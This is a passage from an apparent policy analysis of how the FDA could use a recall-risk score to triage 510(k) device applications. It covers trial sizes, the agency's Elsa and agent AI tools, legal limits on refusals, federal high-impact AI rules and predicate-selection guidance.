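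A trial like this is feasible if extra review has a large effect. About 470 applications a year would score above the high threshold, and about 20% of those devices would probably be recalled within four years. If extra review halved that rate, the trial would need about 200 devices in each group, less than a year's applications, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If extra review lowered the rate only from 20% to 15%, the trial would need about 900 devices in each group. Enrolling them would take nearly four years, followed by another four years to track recalls. Grouping related devices would increase the number of devices needed.

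The FDA should record staff hours, time to decision, withdrawn applications and design changes as well as recalls, because extra questions could reveal a fault that the company then fixes or could simply delay a good device by two months. Experts who did not know which group a device was in could judge whether the fault behind each recall was visible in the application. Class I recalls matter most, but they are probably too rare for a trial of this size to measure well.

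The FDA should test lighter review for low-scoring devices last, because a mistake there could expose patients to a device nobody had properly checked. The agency gets about 1,100 applications for these devices a year. Ruling out a rise in the recall rate from 3% to 5% would take about 900 devices in each group, which the agency could enroll in under two years. It would still have to wait to see how many were recalled before making lighter review routine.

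## AI tools the FDA uses and the legal limits on algorithmic triage

FDA reviewers use AI to search, summarize and draft documents, and officials say none of these tools makes regulatory decisions. A recall-risk model would differ because its scores would affect how closely staff examine a device. Under current law, the FDA could use such scores to choose which 510(k)s to read most carefully, but it could not refuse a 510(k) because of a score. A reviewer who wanted more data would need a reason specific to the device.

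### Elsa and the agent tools

In June 2025 CDRH was testing an assistant, CDRH-GPT, for complex submissions on devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. Two people familiar with the tool told NBC News that it struggled with basic functions such as uploading documents, according to *FDA AI tool slow to overcome shortcomings* in Becker's Hospital Review. The same month the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for staff across the agency. Elsa runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write and answer questions from huge amounts of text.

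Some reviewers distrusted Elsa and told reporters that it could invent studies and regulatory citations, according to Medical Economics, and one said, "Anything you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." These complaints came from a few people in Elsa's first months, so they are poor evidence of how often the current version makes mistakes.

In December 2025 the FDA added agent tools, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The agency lists premarket reviews, "review validation", inspections and meeting management among their uses, but does not explain what review validation involves. The tools are optional for staff. More than 70% of staff had used Elsa by then, with the highest adoption in CDRH and the FDA's biologics center, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*.

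The FDA released a new version, Elsa 4.0, in May 2026. According to the agency, it can draw charts, make scanned documents searchable and find information in large collections of files, and staff can build their own agents with it. The FDA also merged more than 40 systems for applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. This could make predicate research much easier, because a reviewer might be able to ask for every recall of a device's predicates, and of their predicates, without opening each file.

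Neither the December nor the May announcement gives the tools' error rate or the time they save in device reviews. The FDA could measure both on finished 510(k)s by having Elsa list the differences between each device and its predicate, then counting how many of the reviewer's findings are missing from the list.

### Summarizing a file and deciding how much of it to read

The FDA's main safeguard is human checking. The agency says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and outputs. A spokesperson told STAT that staff validate all AI output before using it in any official action, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that officials at a 2026 conference repeated that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule that out for the future.

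Reviewers can catch some errors more easily than others. They can look up a suspicious citation in a minute, but if a summary leaves out a failed wear test, they have to read the original report to find out. A tool that only summarizes can therefore reduce how closely reviewers examine a device, even if nobody intended it to.

The FDA comes closest to AI triage in its factory inspections. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said at the same conference that AI was helping to pick low-risk factories for a pilot program of one-day inspections. Sites with riskier products, such as implants, will probably still get the normal inspection, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. The FDA does not tell factories whether they are in the pilot, and a one-day visit can be extended.

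The FDA has a clearer legal basis for scheduling device inspections by risk than it would have for sorting 510(k)s by recall risk. Congress has told the agency to schedule inspections this way and to consider a factory's past recalls when doing so. The 510(k) test contains no similar instruction.

### Who is in charge of the tools in late 2026

The people who promoted these tools have mostly left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary stepped down in 2026 and that the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer also left. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner that July, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led or governed the FDA-wide work. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the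 agency had another acting commissioner, Brenner, by December 1, and that some analysts expected no permanent one before President Trump's term ends.

The FDA still uses these tools. A web page from November describes them under the name "Super Intelligence" (FDA, 2026), which an executive order now requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The agency is also working on guidance for industry about AI-enabled devices, one of its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026). That guidance covers the products companies sell, not the software FDA reviewers use.

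### What a high score could lawfully support

The FDA could not base a refusal on a high score. Zhalechian and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court wrote in 1996 that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". At the stage when they would apply their algorithm, the main question left is whether the test data demonstrate equivalence, and the algorithm does not use those data. It does use the manufacturer's country, so two identical devices with identical test results could get different scores.

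A company's poor record would not justify withholding clearance either, because the statute generally bars the FDA from doing so over violations unrelated to substantial equivalence, including bad manufacturing practice. The exception is when manufacturing violations are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. The FDA would have to show that risk with evidence about the factory, such as an inspection report.

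A request for more data is harder to judge, because the least-burdensome rule limits reviewers to asking for what they need to decide on equivalence. Suppose a company applies to sell an infusion pump whose predicate was recalled because its battery could fail without warning. If the new pump has a different battery controller and the application contains no test of it under continuous use, the reviewer could explain why this matters to the comparison with the predicate and ask for a bench test. The reviewer would have used the risk score to decide where to look, but the request would be justified without it. The reviewer could not cite a 22% risk of recall as the reason the pump needs a clinical trial.

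If the new pump copies the predicate exactly, including its fault, the company could argue that the two are equally safe. The FDA's best answer would probably be that the new pump should be compared with the corrected version of the predicate. This is a weakness of the equivalence test itself, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

No law sets how many hours a reviewer spends on an application or which specialists take part, so the FDA could give high-scoring applications more reviewer time and more specialists without special legal authority. The extra work would still have to fit within the user-fee deadline of 90 FDA days.

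### Reasons, appeals and confidential files

By law, a company can request a substantive summary of the scientific and regulatory reasons for a significant decision on its 510(k), including how the FDA applied the least-burdensome rule. The company has 30 days from the decision to request a review by a supervisor. In either process, the FDA would find it very hard to defend a refusal based on a secret score. Companies can also ask a supervisor to review a request for data, so reviewers would have to justify those requests in ordinary scientific terms too.

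The FDA's draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 would also require reviewers to state the basis for each deficiency in both PMA and 510(k) reviews.

Confidentiality limits both how the FDA could improve a recall-risk model and what a reviewer could tell a company. Zhalechian and colleagues' model uses public data, so it avoids most of this problem. A better model would probably be trained on the test reports in past applications, but those contain trade secrets. The FDA has promised that its language-model tools, Elsa and the agent tools, are not trained on data that companies submit, and companies would probably expect the same of a recall-risk model.

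An AI tool can retrieve confidential files even if it wasn't trained on them. Hogan Lovells asked whether Elsa would have to "forget" one company's data before reviewing another's application. Officials have since said that HALO keeps each center's data separate, but this doesn't separate competing device makers' data, because CDRH reviews most of their applications. A reviewer who learned of a weakness from a competitor's file could not reveal it in a deficiency letter, but could safely mention a published recall.

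### Federal rules for high-impact AI

A triage tool might also fall under the federal government's rules for its own use of AI. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it and assess its likely effects. The agency then has to monitor the AI, train the people who use it, keep humans accountable and give those affected a way to appeal. HHS, the FDA's parent department, has a plan for following the memo, and the plan covers the FDA.

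Software that refused or cleared devices would clearly be high-impact. A tool that sent some devices to a lighter review probably would be too, since it would determine how thoroughly those devices were checked before reaching patients. The FDA could more easily argue that a warning to a reviewer, who still does the full review, is not a principal basis for a decision. That argument would weaken if reviewers nearly always followed the warnings.

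HHS has so far labeled few AI uses "high-impact", and FedScoop describes the lack of such uses in the department's 2025 inventory of AI tools as a shortcoming. The FDA would do well to meet the requirements for high-impact uses however it labels the tool, because they involve much the same testing that any recall-risk model needs.

### The draft guidance on choosing predicates

The FDA has already proposed a way to use recall history without an algorithm. In September 2023 it published draft guidance on how companies should choose a predicate. Zhalechian and colleagues list three of its recommendations, which are to choose predicates that:

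- continue to perform safely and as intended
- have no unresolved safety problems with their design or use
- have not had a design-related recall

The draft also asks companies to explain their choice in the public summary of the 510(k).

These recommendations are more precise than the model about recalls. The model counts every recall of a predicate, including those for misprinted labels, whereas the draft singles out design faults, which a new device is more likely to inherit. But the draft has no method for weighing several warning signs together.

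The draft would not change the legal test, so the FDA could not refuse an application solely because its predicate had a design-related recall. But the reviewer would have a published basis for asking how the new device avoids the predicate's design fault.

The FDA's guidance on choosing predicates still seems to be a draft. The agency listed it among the guidances planned for fiscal 2026, but Zhalechian and colleagues call it a draft in a version of their paper that cites web pages consulted in August 2026. A draft does not bind anyone, and final guidance would not bind companies either.

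### Three ways to use a recall-risk score

The FDA could decide applications by the score alone, use the score to route them to deeper or lighter review, or show it to the reviewer as a warning.

| Design | Is it legal now? | Main benefit | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decision | No, for both refusals and clearances | Largest saving in staff time | Refuses many sound devices and clears some that fail the legal test |
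| Routing to deeper or lighter review | Yes, if staff still decide on equivalence | Moves hours from simple files to risky ones | Lighter review misses a fault |
| Warning to the reviewer | Yes | Cheap and easy to withdraw | Reviewers ignore it, or relax when it is absent |

Automatic refusals would need a new law. So would automatic clearances, because a low chance of recall does not show that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. Adding a brief human check would not remove that need if the reviewer simply confirmed the algorithm's score.

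Mistaken clearances are also hard to undo. The FDA once tried to rescind its clearance of a knee implant, Menaflex, after deciding the clearance was a mistake. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency should have used the formal process for reclassifying a device, which requires public notice and comment. An algorithm that wrongly cleared 20 devices in a year could leave the FDA with years of work to reverse those clearances.

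Routing applications to deeper or lighter review is more promising. Deeper review could mean adding a specialist before the reviewer writes to the company. Lighter review would still have to cover every question in the equivalence test, but staff could accept more test summaries without reading the full reports, as they already do for Special 510(k)s. The law would probably allow this for well-understood devices, though the FDA would have to avoid treating a low score as a substitute for missing evidence.

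The danger is in the group given lighter review, because its low recall rate so far comes from devices that had a full review and may not hold without one. The FDA could limit the harm by letting reviewers move any application to full review and by fully reviewing a random sample of low-scoring applications.

A warning would save no time, but it would add little work. At its high threshold, the main version of the rule would flag about 470 applications a year. If each warning led to five extra hours of work, they would add about 2,350 hours, or slightly more than one staff-year. Most of the warnings would be for devices that never had a recall, so reviewers might soon start to ignore them. The rule would also miss most devices with later recalls, so reviewers should not treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

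A warning is also more useful when it states a specific fact, such as "The predicate had two battery recalls in the past three years," than when it gives only a score, such as "High risk: 22%." The fact gives the reviewer an issue to look into and can be checked in the public database, while the score gives no indication of what to do. Elsa might already be able to write such notes without a risk model. The FDA could reasonably start with them, because a factual note is easier to verify than a score and would probably provide much of the same benefit.

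### New companies and new types of device

A score could put new companies at a disadvantage even though the model doesn't use a company's history. An established manufacturer often uses its own older device as a predicate. If that device was recalled, the manufacturer knows what went wrong and can show how it fixed the fault. A start-up that uses a competitor's device as a predicate may know only what is in the recall notice, so it could need extra tests to answer the same question. Since about half of 510(k) applicants are small businesses, many could face this problem. Reviewers could reduce it by accepting evidence that the new device doesn't have the fault, without asking how the competitor fixed its device.

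For new types of device, the score could be too high or too low. The first 510(k) for a new type often has a recent De Novo device as its predicate. The model would tend to raise the estimated risk because the predicate is recent. But a recent predicate has also had little time to be recalled, and its lack of recalls would lower the estimate. The model would have few past examples of the type to correct either error.

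Full review is the sensible default for these devices until the FDA has several years of data on them. That would deny companies with new technology the benefit of faster review, but leave them no worse off than they are today.

### Whether to publish the risk factors

Zhalechian and colleagues propose publishing only the main risk factors as a compromise. They argue that some openness would shorten reviews and encourage companies to design safer devices.

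How much of the score's formula the FDA could justify keeping secret depends on how it uses the score. If the score only affects which applications get a second specialist, the company loses little by not knowing the formula, since it still receives reasons for every question and for the final decision. The one-day inspections work similarly. If the score decided the outcome, the company could not appeal properly without seeing how the FDA calculated it.

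Keeping the model secret may not work for long. Zhalechian and colleagues have published all 17 predictors and the two thresholds in their main example, and their data came from public records. A consultant could build a similar model and test which combination of predicates gives the lowest score. Even if the FDA trained its own version on different data, the two models would probably agree on many devices. The AI strategy of HHS, the FDA's parent department, also favors disclosure. It calls for full inventories of AI uses and openness about how agencies manage the risks.

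If the formula is published, a company might drop a predicate with a design fault and base its device on a safer one. That would be welcome, and the FDA's draft guidance recommends it. It would be harmful if the company changed the cited predicate without changing the device. Keeping the formula secret would do little to prevent this, because anyone can guess that a recent recall would raise concern. A reviewer could catch it by comparing the new device with the company's other products, including any not mentioned in the application, and asking about any recalled product that shares its design.
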